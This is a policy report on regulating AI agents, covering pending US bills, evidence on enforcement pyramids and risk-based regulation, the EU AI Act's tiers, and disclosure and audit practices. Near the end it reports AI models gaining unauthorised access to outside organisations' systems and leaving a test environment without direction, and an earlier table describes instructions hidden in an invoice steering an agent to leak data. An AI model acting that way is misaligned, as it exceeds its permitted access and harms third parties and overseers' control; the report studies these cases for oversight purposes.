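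| **Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act** | Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September | A permanent ban on superintelligence, and a new government department for AI |

The MONITOR Act is the clearest example of prior authorisation. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The Sanders bill is closer to Cohen and colleagues' proposal, because it would forbid a kind of AI outright.

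The SAFE AI Act would include civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Hashim and colleagues say the draft would also put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when a model does something unintended that harms a third party. That rule would help with the gap in developers' liability that worries Rossini. But most of the Act's measures would start only after 18 months, which is a long time in AI.

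According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the original FRONTIER Act included transparency requirements, independent audits, incident reporting and an emergency power. It also overrode some state laws, but the revised bill no longer overrides those that are stronger.

Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that negotiators on another Senate bill wanted AI companies to owe a duty of care, and that the draft would override state AI laws. In October, Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, wrote that a reported bill from Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar was far from a deal. They also noted that Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, supported a "kill switch" for models that go rogue.

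All of these proposals will lapse if they haven't passed by the time the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Separately, the White House's AI task force has given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others in a letter asking the Senate for mandatory standards set by the government and compulsory independent audits (ARI, 2026). They argued that voluntary transparency goes only as far as companies allow.

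The main bills focus on models, but much of an agent's risk lies with the company that sets it up. Knight's disaster began with a faulty installation at the firm, so a licence for the router's design might not have prevented it.

### Costs, small companies and ageing rules

Delaying a useful agent is expensive. Suppose an agent would save a hospital £2 million a year and approval takes six months, so the wait costs £1 million. If the approval process removes a 1% chance of £20 million in harm, the process is worth only £200,000, and the hospital should have gone ahead without it. If the possible harm is £500 million, the process is worth £5 million and justifies the wait. Supporters of prior authorisation can accept this arithmetic and require authorisation only for agents that could do very serious damage. For many other agents, a read-only account or a spending cap costs little and needs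 no official's approval.

The costs are also proportionally higher for small companies. A £300,000 application is 0.03% of turnover for a company with sales of £1 billion, and 30% for one with sales of £1 million. Established companies may therefore benefit if licensing keeps competitors out, even when they sincerely believe it is necessary. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI once openly advocated licensing for powerful models, and that the federal government later worried about overregulation and its chilling effect.

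It makes more sense to exempt agents that can't do much damage, whoever runs them, than to exempt small companies. Exempting small companies would make it easier for them to deploy agents, but they are the least able to pay for a disaster. Governments could also help small operators buy ready-made limits. For example, a bank could offer business accounts with built-in payment caps, so that a sole trader wouldn't have to design them.

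The rules may also go out of date. Capitol Releases quotes Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI governance organisation Fathom and supports the FRONTIER Act: "Trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work." Hadfield agrees that AI is too complex and changes too fast for governments to specify in detail what developers should do. Her 2023 proposal set its first threshold just above OpenAI's GPT-4, then the largest model available, and she expected the threshold to change.

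A list of dangerous models needs constant revision, but a cap on payments still makes sense when an operator replaces the model behind its agent. Similarly, regulators didn't have to predict how trading software would develop, because the market access rule required checks on the orders that the software sent.

Freedman and Hadfield would give independent private bodies a larger role. In the "regulatory markets" that Hadfield proposed with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, the government sets the required result, such as driverless cars having fewer accidents than human drivers. It then licenses competing private regulators, which work out the technical requirements and inspect the companies that choose them. The regulators can update their methods without waiting for new legislation.

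Private regulators would be tempted to be lenient, since the companies they inspect are also their customers. The government would respond by withdrawing the licences of regulators whose methods didn't achieve the required result. That could work for car accidents, which happen often enough to measure, but for a rare catastrophe, a lax regulator and a strict one could have identical records for years.

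## Do companies change their conduct when regulators escalate?

Knight Capital's failure shows that even a legal duty to install binding limits works only if companies carry it out. The enforcement pyramid depends especially on how companies react, because its mild measures work partly through fear of the harsher ones above them. Researchers have looked for this effect in nursing homes, listed companies and businesses under investigation. They have found better evidence that inspections and combinations of measures change conduct than that the threat of severe penalties does.

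### The nursing-home test

Australian nursing homes were a good place to look for a deterrent effect. After scandals in the 1980s over neglected residents, the federal government introduced 31 standards of care in 1987. For *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, Braithwaite and Makkai (1991) interviewed the chief executives of 410 homes in regions around Sydney, Melbourne, Brisbane and Adelaide. Of these homes, 242 came from a stratified random sample, in which 96% of the homes selected agreed to take part. The homes had about 40 employees each and almost no middle managers, so a chief executive who feared a penalty could tell the staff directly what to do.

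Government inspectors rated each home on every standard, which gave it a compliance score out of 31. The average was 26. The researchers then asked each chief executive to imagine that the home kept failing six standards, and to say how likely the government was to find out. They also asked how likely each sanction was if the home still hadn't fixed the problems a year later, and how bad it would be.

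Multiplying the three answers gives the expected penalty. On average, the chief executives put the chance that the federal government would notice at 76%, and the chance that it would then cut off all funding at 42%. The median chief executive thought this five times as bad as losing funding for new residents only. If losing funding for new residents counts as 1, the expected penalty is 0.76 × 0.42 × 5, or about 1.6. If fear of penalties drives compliance, chief executives who expect larger penalties should run better homes.

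Nursing homes did not reliably comply better when their chief executives expected punishment to be more likely or more severe. When Braithwaite and Makkai analysed the state governments' sanctions separately, homes tended to comply a little better if their chief executives thought the state would detect breaches, but this effect disappeared when all sanctions were analysed together. The researchers tried eight ways of finding support for deterrence theory, including analysing only profit-making homes and only the 64 chief executives who owned all or part of their home. Even the prospect of a year in jail had no significant effect among these owners.

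Penalties may still affect conduct. All the homes faced the same possible sanctions, and Braithwaite and Makkai thought that the chief executives greatly overestimated the risk of detection and punishment, so the study mostly compared worried executives with more worried ones. The interviews also took place before the government had taken formal action against any of the homes, so they tested the threat of escalation, not escalation itself.

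Makkai and Braithwaite (1994) followed the homes over time in *Dialectics of Corporate Deterrence* and found that threats improved compliance under unemotional managers but worsened it under emotional ones. They had looked for this difference in their 1991 analysis without finding it. Managers who felt guilty about breaches went on to run more compliant homes. Makkai and Braithwaite warned that it would be "folly" to conclude that regulators could do without sanctions.

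The inspectors' manner mattered too. *Reintegrative Shaming and Compliance with Regulatory Standards* (Braithwaite, 1994) reports that compliance improved after visits from teams that believed in "reintegrative shaming", or condemning the breach while treating the managers with respect, and fell after visits from teams that stigmatised managers. Results for homes visited by tolerant, understanding teams were in between. These findings support what Ayres and Braithwaite say about treating managers as responsible people, but provide little evidence about the upper levels of the pyramid.

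### Penalties, inspections and mixtures of both

Nielsen and Parker (2009) examined escalation more directly in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*. They asked Australian businesses how they and the regulator had reacted to each other during an investigation. They looked for tit for tat and for "restorative justice", in which the regulator tries to get the company to accept responsibility and repair the harm.

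Nielsen and Parker found little sign that regulators were using tit for tat. Where they were, there was a little evidence that it changed companies' behaviour, but not their attitudes. Restorative justice had clearer effects on attitudes and none on behaviour. The survey measured companies' perceptions, and a company may remember a justified penalty as unprovoked. Even so, the result makes it harder to cite an existing regulator as proof that the pyramid works, because that regulator may not be using it.

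*Important new Melbourne Law School study sheds light on the application*, from the Australian Institute of Company Directors, reports that the pattern of penalties for breaches of directors' duties in Australia did not fit an enforcement pyramid, in which regulators consider lenient measures before harsh ones.

The broadest evidence comes from *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), a meta-analysis that pooled 80 effect sizes from 58 studies of corporate crime. It compared laws, punitive sanctions, regulatory policies such as inspections, and combinations of treatments. Among the single treatments, only regulatory policy significantly reduced offending by companies, and not consistently. Combinations of treatments consistently reduced offending by both companies and individuals.

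Braithwaite lists Schell-Busey and colleagues' review among the evidence that responsive regulation is effective. It offers some support, but a regulator can mix treatments without escalating through a pyramid, for example by inspecting, educating and fining everybody in the same month. In his published response, *In Search of Donald Campbell* (2016), Braithwaite accepted that exactly how to combine punishment and persuasion was still a question for research. The underlying studies also have problems, and an evidence map by the research funder 3ie gives the review a confidence rating of "low".

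Some of the most favourable evidence for responsive regulation comes from the stock market. Australian listed companies must promptly publish information that would affect their share price, and the regulator can respond to breaches with a range of sanctions. Braithwaite cites *Responsive Enforcement Strategy and Corporate Compliance with Disclosure Regulations* (Choi, Chen and colleagues, 2016) as further evidence for his approach. In a thesis on the same subject, Choi infers compliance from market data, reasoning that analysts should make better forecasts if companies disclose more. Choi found that analysts' forecasts became more accurate and closer to one another after the regulator fully adopted a responsive strategy. Shares also became easier to trade, compared with shares in New Zealand.

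An earlier change to the same regime had a weaker effect. In *The Impact of Statutory Sanctions on the Level and Information Content*, Brown, Taylor and Walter found that forecasts did not become more accurate after civil and criminal penalties for disclosure failures were introduced, and that any increase in disclosure was confined to smaller companies and poor performers. Together, the two results suggest that how a regulator uses its penalties matters more than whether they exist. But the studies cover different changes, and market data can't show whether any particular company was hiding something.

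Mild penalties may also influence companies that don't receive them. *The effectiveness of sanctions on disclosure regulation* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2023) found that after the Australian regulator imposed a civil or administrative sanction on one company, shares in other companies in its industry became easier to trade. The paper concludes that lighter, cheaper sanctions are useful.

The prospect of scrutiny can also change companies' conduct. Chicago Booth's *Increased Enforcement Can Drive Down Stock Values* describes a study of companies in sectors that an accounting regulator had singled out for review. These companies appeared to improve their disclosures, and they paid about $32,000 (around 4%) more in audit fees than companies outside those sectors. It was unclear whether the improvement was worth the cost.

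None of the Australian studies randomly assigned companies to gentle or harsh treatment, which would be the most convincing test. Van Rooij and Fine, in *How to Punish a Corporation*, want regulators and researchers to run experiments on inspections and on what officials say after a penalty, because they think the wrong message about punishment can lead to more violations. Yeager (2016), in *The Elusive Deterrence of Corporate Crime*, finds it surprising how little scientific knowledge there is about deterring corporate crime, given its cost.

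### The compliance trap

Punishment can backfire when people think the offence wasn't really wrong. In 2006 the legal scholar Christine Parker called this problem the "compliance trap". When a law has little moral or political support, companies treat breaches as technicalities if the regulator negotiates gently. If it imposes a heavy penalty, managers resent being branded as criminals by an official they consider unreasonable, and they may find sympathetic politicians who are willing to rein the regulator in.

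As chair of Australia's competition regulator, Allan Fels aggressively used the media to promote enforcement against companies that broke competition and consumer law. Parker and Nielsen report in *The Fels Effect* that opinions were sharply divided on whether this was desirable or effective.

One possible solution is to start with persuasion. Parker (2021), in *From Responsive Regulation to Ecological Compliance*, explains that the pyramid is meant to make punishment look legitimate by having the regulator try talking first. This should help when a company objects to how officials have treated it. It is less likely to help when the company thinks the rule itself is stupid, since it will still think so after the talks.

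Gezelius (2019), in *Consequences of Tit-for-Tat Enforcement*, proposes that escalation works best when the law matches people's moral views: they support what it requires, accept the authority of whoever made it, and agree with how it assigns blame. The paper bases this hypothesis on earlier research and does not test it, but it fits what happened in English fisheries. To stay within their quotas, fishermen sometimes had to throw dead fish back into the sea, which they regarded as unnatural. Inspectors could visit only a small share of boats and landings, so the system relied on skippers to report their own catches, and under-reporting was extensive.

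### Baldwin and Black's critique

The best-known critique of the pyramid, Baldwin and Black's *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008), discusses the fisheries case. It draws on an official audit of fisheries enforcement and 50 interviews at Defra, the British environment department. Baldwin and Black thought Ayres and Braithwaite had improved on the old argument over whether to punish or persuade, but had paid too little attention to the conditions in which regulators work.

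A company may fail to respond to a regulator because something else matters more to it. Competitors may be cutting the same corner, or everyone in the trade may regard the practice as normal. Companies also differ in their ability to comply. A fine can make a manager want to comply, but it doesn't supply the necessary knowledge or staff. If a regulator already knows that advice won't work on a particular group, Baldwin and Black think it should start higher up the pyramid to save time.

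Regulators may also lack the staff to make return visits, the political backing to prosecute, or a penalty between a letter and a ban. In fisheries, officials issued some written warnings only if the same evidence would probably have stood up in court, so even a mild step could require a lot of work. Several bodies may regulate the same activity, as when Defra, local councils and the police all dealt with illegally dumped waste. A company that hears different things from different officials may not realise that any of them is escalating.

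Baldwin and Black also argue that regulatory tools work by different "logics". Advice relies on trust, which prosecution can destroy. When Defra prosecuted farmers under vague laws about ploughing uncultivated land, the National Farmers' Union stopped cooperating, and it became hard to give farmers advice. Not everyone ranks penalties in the same order, either. Bad publicity may hurt a supermarket more than a fine would, but it might hardly affect a company that customers have never heard of.

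Like Gunningham and Sinclair, Baldwin and Black think gradual escalation can be wrong where the danger is catastrophic. They also report the objection that a regulator can treat a cooperative company leniently after it causes widespread harm, yet punish an uncooperative one severely over something trivial.

Their alternative divides enforcement into five tasks. The examples for AI agents in the table are hypothetical.

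| Task | In English fisheries | For AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| **Detecting** bad conduct | Nobody could work out how many breaches went unseen | Finding agents that misuse their access, including ones that no operator has reported |
| **Developing a response** | England did not yet use some powers that other countries had, such as putting observers on boats | Obtaining the power to order a spending cap as well as to impose a fine |
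| **Enforcing** on the ground | Inspectors concentrated on high-risk fisheries, but different bodies sometimes duplicated inspections | Deciding which operators to visit and when to stop negotiating |
| **Assessing** the results | Officials had no clear set of outcomes to measure | Measuring whether harmful actions have become rarer, not just counting inspections |
| **Modifying** the approach | Defra extended satellite surveillance and the rule that larger boats land their catch at particular ports | Changing a test that a newer model can pass without being any safer |

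Baldwin and Black say that at each stage a regulator should consider companies' attitudes, its own institutional setting, how its tools interact, whether they are working and what has changed. This would be hard for an agency that can't afford enough inspectors. Baldwin and Black admit that their system would be hard to implement, but think the alternative is an expensive way of "shooting in the dark". They later applied their system to risk-based regulation.

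Braithwaite had already accepted some of these points. By 2002, he thought a regulator should still open with negotiation, but then respond according to a company's motives and abilities: keep talking to companies that want to put things right, threaten calculating ones, and take licences away from incompetent or irrational ones. Baldwin and Black reply that this breaks with the tit-for-tat game, which assumed a rational company. His approach also requires officials to tell a calculating manager from an incompetent one, and the two can look very similar from outside.

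Braithwaite responds to the objection that regulators are weak by proposing "networked escalation", in which campaign groups and other businesses add pressure that a government can't apply alone. He designed it for poor countries facing powerful corporations. Baldwin and Black doubt that such networks will reliably correct their own mistakes, because their members may lack good information or disagree about what to do.

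Braithwaite also says that listening flexibly is more fundamental to his theory than the pyramid. This makes Nielsen and Parker's results less damaging to the theory, but it also makes the theory harder to test and gives officials less guidance on when to stop listening. In his more recent work, Braithwaite puts little faith in severe punishment. Braithwaite (2018) calls the evidence that deterrence reduces crime thin, although he would keep deterrence as one layer among several. In *Maximal Accountability with Minimally Sufficient Punishment*, Braithwaite (2022) argues against maximising corporate punishment, because governments also have to decide how much to spend on detection, warnings and repairing the harm to victims.

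Many regulators have adopted the enforcement pyramid even though it is hard to use, but this is weak evidence that companies respond to it. Mascini (2013), in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, accepts that the pyramid was useful but suggests that it was also popular because it suited inspectors and scholars. Inspectors liked a theory that supported their professional discretion. Scholars liked having a practical way to improve regulation, especially one that fitted a period when governments preferred to treat the control of business as a technical matter. In Mascini's view, the literature neglected the moral and political questions about capitalism that had been central to Ayres and Braithwaite's book as a result.

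### What carries over to AI agents

None of these studies covered companies that build or use AI agents, and builders would probably respond differently from users. A few large providers develop the leading models. They expect to deal with the same regulators for years and can afford lawyers who track every warning, so their situation is fairly close to the repeated game that tit for tat assumes.

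However, AI providers are much less like the nursing homes. Braithwaite and Makkai note that top managers in larger organisations often don't know about decisions to break the law, because middle managers make them. A provider's chief executive might promise a regulator that approval steps will be on by default, while a product team facing a launch date ships them switched off. *Deterring Corporate Crime* (2022) argues that penalties on companies help deter the individuals inside them, but only if governments reliably detect and punish most offenders. It also argues against exempting a company from liability just because it has an apparently effective compliance programme. By the same reasoning, a provider shouldn't escape a penalty just because it has published a good safety policy.

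Small operators are harder to reach. Suppose a regulator is responsible for 20,000 of them and can make 400 visits a year. Even without repeat visits, which escalation requires, each operator would be inspected only about once in 50 years. A penalty for one operator might make others more careful, as it seems to have done among Australian listed companies, but a dentist with an AI booking agent is less likely than a listed company to keep track of what regulators are doing.

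The dentist may also be willing to comply. If the booking agent can read every patient's medical file, that may be because nobody at the practice knows how to restrict it, and they wouldn't learn how from being fined. The supplier could fix the problem for thousands of practices by changing a default setting, so a regulator with legal power over the supplier might achieve more by escalating against it than by visiting its customers.

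A penalty doesn't deter an AI agent, so it can affect the agent only if someone changes the model, instructions or permissions. This makes compliance easier in one respect. While a nursing home has to change the habits of 40 people, an operator can restrict every copy of an agent that uses a shared account by removing a permission from that account.

But the people in charge have to choose a change that works. A frightened manager may add a line to the agent's instructions and sincerely report that the problem is solved, and under more pressure may only add more lines. The regulator would do better to specify the result it wants and have someone test whether the agent achieves it. If neither the operator nor the supplier can work out why an agent keeps misbehaving, a bigger fine won't help them find out, and it makes more sense to suspend the agent.

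## Can an agent's risk be known in advance and seen in use?

A regulator needs to know what harm an agent could do before putting it in the right fixed tier, and needs to find out that something has gone wrong before escalating against the agent's operator. Regulators of banks, food producers and polluting factories have also struggled to get this kind of information, although the businesses they regulate usually change more slowly than agents do.

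### What a risk score leaves out

After the financial crisis of 2007–9, Julia Black and Robert Baldwin extended their criticism of the enforcement pyramid to risk-based regulation. *Really Responsive Risk-Based Regulation* (Black and Baldwin, 2010) describes how most such schemes work. The regulator estimates how much damage a firm's business could do and how likely that damage is, adjusts for how well the firm manages its risks, and gives it a score. Inspectors then concentrate on the firms with the highest scores.

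The scores tend to reflect what regulators can easily measure. Environmental regulators relied on past breaches and on whether a firm had a particular management system, which are both weak predictors of what the firm will do next. Other regulators relied more on their supervisors' judgement, but some of them checked old assessments and found that supervisors had overrated firms' controls by about 30%. An operator of AI agents might have a clean record because it is careful or because it doesn't check its logs for problems.

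Officials can also become so attached to a scoring system that they miss anything it wasn't built to find, which Black and Baldwin call "model myopia". Before the financial crisis, regulators believed that bundling loans into securities spread the risk safely among many investors, but it concentrated the risk, and assessing firms one at a time didn't reveal this.

Operators with low risk scores can together do a lot of harm. Suppose that 20 operators run agents expected to cause £100,000 of harm a year per operator, and 10,000 run agents expected to cause £500 each. The larger group's expected harm is £5 million a year and the smaller group's is £2 million, but a regulator that inspects the highest-scoring operators first may never visit anyone in the larger group.

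A high score also does not show where enforcement will reduce risk the most. Black and Baldwin compare two imaginary companies. Scatterco presents 90 units of risk, but £5,000 of enforcement removes only 20 of them because the company is disorganised and has many sites. Millco presents 80 units, and the same £5,000 removes 60 because it has one site and its managers take instruction well. A regulator that always starts with the highest score will spend the £5,000 on Scatterco and remove a third as much risk as it would have at Millco.

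Regulators with too few inspectors often rely on firms' own checks, which may measure the wrong thing. When Britain's financial regulator told firms to show that they treated customers fairly, some firms surveyed customer satisfaction. The regulator objected that customers who don't understand an investment can be happy with it even if it doesn't suit them. A retailer that judged its refund agent by customer ratings would make a similar mistake, since fraudsters who got refunds would presumably rate it highly.

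The crisis is not clear evidence against risk-based regulation. Banks in Australia and Canada, whose regulators had well-developed risk-based systems, fared far better than those in other Western countries. Random inspections can also uncover risks that a scoring system misses, if inspectors look beyond the usual checklist. But they are a partial remedy, and a regulator would need many of them to learn much about 10,000 small operators.

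### The same agent with more tools

If an agent is misclassified under the EU AI Act, the relevant duties may not apply to it at all. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act's tiers suit agents badly because the tiers depend largely on intended use, and a general-purpose agent has no stable intended use. Its risks come from its tools, its permissions and the systems around it, all of which can change after the provider has classified it.

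Take a hypothetical company that uses an agent to process suppliers' invoices and gradually gives it more to do.

| Stage | What the agent can do | What could go wrong | High-risk under the Act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Reads invoices and drafts a list of payments for an employee to make | A wrong amount, which the employee may notice | No |
| **2** | Also sends emails | Instructions hidden in an invoice make it send confidential prices to a competitor | No |
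| **3** | Also pays invoices under £5,000 by itself | It pays a series of fake invoices before anyone checks | No |
| **4** | Also takes suppliers' bank details from a second agent, which updates them from incoming emails | One forged email diverts every payment meant for a genuine supplier | No |

Paying suppliers is neither a listed high-risk use nor part of a regulated product, so the agent's legal class never changes. The Commission's draft guidelines would treat linked agents as one system if together they served a high-risk purpose, but the combined purpose of these two agents is still to pay suppliers.

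Testing the agents separately might not reveal the danger at stage 4. The second agent is supposed to update bank details and the first is supposed to pay the account on file, so money can go to a thief without either agent exceeding its permissions.

Many products already support this sort of expansion. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 prominent agents and found that 20 support the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools. Six, all business platforms, support a protocol for connecting agents to one another.

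Classification can be difficult even when the use stays the same. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 AI uses. The study predates the final text of the Act, so the figure may be lower now. Some cases are still unclear, such as an agent that trains a company's employees on the job. Vocational training is on the high-risk list, but the company may not count as a training institution.

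The Act also requires high-risk systems to be accurate, which is hard to test for some agents. Accuracy makes sense as a test for software that reads X-rays, because doctors can check the answers. But an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance has to balance need, efficiency and local priorities, and there may be no single correct answer to check against.

### Many companies, occasional checks

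The "many hands problem" also makes an agent's risk hard to see, because each company knows only part of it. Gardhouse and colleagues think this gap in knowledge is worst for tools. A company that makes a tool for agents may be neither a model provider nor a system provider under the Act. In that case, the Act relies mainly on contracts to make the company share what it knows.

HubSpot's Breeze lets businesses build their own agents. According to Staufer and colleagues, HubSpot cannot anticipate every way a business will use the agent it builds, and the business cannot inspect how the model behaves.

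Gardhouse and colleagues also read the Act as placing only minimal duties on operators to use the oversight measures that providers must design. The Act doesn't clearly require operators to set up anything beyond basic staffing and monitoring, even though they are closest to what the agent is doing.

Regulators get much of their information before a product goes on sale, and later updates may come only in periodic reports. Information that is accurate when a company writes it can be wrong a month later. An inspector who spends two days a year watching an agent that runs continuously sees about 0.5% of its work. Logs can cover the rest, but the inspector would still need time and expertise to interpret them.

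That expertise is scarce. The EU's AI Office had about 125 staff in late 2025, spread over six units, some of which don't work on enforcement. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, had about 30 people working almost entirely on the risks from advanced models acting as agents. It offered research engineers and similar staff $200,000 to $340,000 a year, while the AI Office paid senior technical staff $52,000 to $109,000. Gardhouse and colleagues want regulators to have continuing access to data on how agents behave in practice, and suggest that the AI Office start by pooling the information companies already submit under the Act.

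### In defence of classifying by use

Defenders of the Act can reply that its classes are less static than critics suggest. The Commission can update the list of uses, and in its draft guidelines it presses providers of general-purpose agents to state clearly which uses they exclude. Gardhouse and colleagues themselves say the guidelines provide much-needed clarity.

The July 2026 amendments also address part of the information problem. An operator that puts an ordinary system to a high-risk use takes on a provider's duties, and the original provider must now help it meet them. That help includes documentation, known limitations and ways the system fails, and technical access for testing. The original provider doesn't have to help, however, if it "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt the system for high-risk use. A provider can therefore use much the same statement to stay out of the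 high-risk tier and to avoid helping an operator who ignores it.

The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, under which providers of the most capable ones should test them with tools and as part of larger systems, not just as chatbots. When Gardhouse and colleagues wrote, 24 providers had signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but not Meta. Once authorities suspect a problem, they can demand documents and data, enter premises unannounced and, in some circumstances, examine source code.

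This answer works well when an agent's purpose changes. If the company in the example used its invoice agent to decide which employees to dismiss, the agent would become high-risk and the duties for high-risk systems would apply. But the answer is poor if the agent gains a payment tool while its purpose stays the same. Defenders of the tiers could reasonably say that fraud and payment law should deal with stolen money. A legislature could also keep the tiers and add a duty to reassess any agent that gains the power to make payments, delete data or contact outsiders.

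### What developers publish

Outsiders could judge agents better if developers published how they tested them. Staufer and colleagues looked for 45 facts about each of the 30 agents in their index, using public documents and correspondence with developers up to the end of 2025. Eight of those facts concerned safety, evaluation and social impact, and the researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries in that group (56%).

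| What the index looked for | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No internal safety results disclosed | 25 |
| No information on testing by third parties | 23 |
| Results on capability benchmarks | 9 |
| A safety document, or "system card", for the agent itself | 4 |
| Documented third-party testing | 3 |

The four agents with their own system cards were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Other developers often published tests of the model alone, which don't show how it behaves with tools and memory. Agents for businesses had the largest gaps, lacking 66% of the safety information, compared with 44% for chat products. An operator choosing controls for its staff's agents may therefore have the least information to base them on.

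Some agents are also hard to recognise in use. Only seven publish stable technical details that a website could use to identify them, and six present themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers. A public register of agents would be of limited use to a shop that can't tell whether its customer is an agent.

A developer may have run a test even if its entry is empty. Staufer and colleagues didn't test the agents, and only four companies sent substantive comments on their entries. Their index also leaves out agents that companies built for internal use, so it doesn't show how well a typical bank or hospital documents its own. Still, Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) had already found in *The AI Agent Index* that developers disclosed plenty about what their agents could do but little about safety. Most developers still disclosed little about safety at the end of that year, which supports Staufer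 and colleagues' view that voluntary reporting is insufficient.

The index also points to a cumulative risk of the kind that worried Black and Baldwin. Almost all of the 30 agents rely on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. A flaw in one of these models could affect thousands of operators at once, including many that a regulator would consider low-risk. But evaluators can also learn something about most of the market by studying three model families.

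### Incident reports and audits

Lawmakers can also make companies report failures after they happen. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced AI models 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours when it takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the New York law covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and a first violation can cost up to $1 million.

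Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. Until then, state officials will depend heavily on what companies choose to tell them and on whistleblowers, whom California's law protects.

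Gardhouse and colleagues note that the California and New York laws base their strictest duties on the kind of developer rather than the kind of system. This avoids classifying every agent, but it can miss capable agents from smaller companies. It also does little to regulate operators. If a retailer gives its agent too much access and the agent wipes the customer database, a law for large model developers doesn't require the retailer to report the incident, and the developer may never hear about it.

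The EU's reporting duty extends further down the chain, to providers and operators of high-risk systems. For providers, the duty depends on establishing a causal link between the system and the harm, which may be difficult when a model, a tool and a second agent from different companies all contributed. These providers must investigate serious incidents, but Gardhouse and colleagues find no specific requirement to report the results.

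Penalties can make companies less forthcoming, as prosecutions did with English farmers. Black and Baldwin give another example from two Australian financial regulators. APRA supervised risky institutions closely but didn't take formal enforcement action against them, while ASIC relied much more on deterrence. An Australian lawyer joked that firms gave APRA the information it wanted, but "when ASIC asks, they call their lawyers". This is only an anecdote, but the problem is real, and one way round it is to punish companies more severely for concealing an incident than for having one.

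### What METR could check

The best current evidence on outside scrutiny comes from Anthropic, which publishes long reports on the risks from its models and has let METR review parts of them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models acting on goals that their developer didn't intend. The argument depends on a chain of claims, including that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities and that severe, widespread misalignment unknown to the company is very unlikely. Anthropic's previous report had rated the risk "very low", according to a blogger's reading, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

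METR published its review of this argument on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because Anthropic's safeguards or training could be relied on. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

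Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and describe their review as "relatively lightweight". They could judge whether the evidence supported the conclusions, but could not check the evidence itself. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed passages but did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes in response to its comments.

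Reviewers with better access can test more. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, Anthropic supplied extensive non-public data as well as the private report. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for automating AI research. The blogger notes that Anthropic's best tests in this area were no longer informative because the models had reached the top of the scale. In an earlier review of the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) found that the section didn't adequately support its conclusion, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

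Giving auditors more access can't make up for a lack of methods. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature because the companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. There is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, and a good score may only mean that the model learned in training to do well on the test. This is a serious problem for the Illinois audits if they are meant to establish that a model is safe. Auditors could more easily check whether a company had followed its published procedures, or whether an agent could exceed a spending cap.

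Anthropic has also had trouble finding out what its agents had done. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, it disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed some transcripts. The company found them in August while gathering material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious.

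The fourth incident went unnoticed for about seven months, even though the company had the records, the staff and a strong reason to look. Preparing for an outside review helped uncover it, which is a good argument for requiring such reviews. A regulator running a similar search across thousands of operators would first need them to keep their agents' records in a form that others could read.

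## Can regulators escalate fast enough?

A regulator can't begin to escalate until somebody notices a problem, and Anthropic took about seven months to notice one of its own agents' break-ins. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their agents had got into other organisations' computers. European and British officials have been responding since then, and their response is a test of how quickly regulators act once they know.

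### Two laboratory incidents

On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a website where developers store and share AI models and data. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that the company called the break-in an "unprecedented cyber incident" and promised to support a joint investigation. According to MLex (2026), the models had left their test environment without human direction. Soon after, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests.

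Both happened while the companies were testing the models, not while customers were using them, so the incidents are poor evidence of how often deployed agents do such things. Claude was taking a cybersecurity test, which gave it a reason, unlike a shop's refund agent, to look for ways into computers.

They do show that an agent can get past a boundary its own developer was relying on. Deployed agents may also have real passwords and payment cards, so they can do damage without breaking into anything. Most operators have fewer experts watching their agents than OpenAI does.

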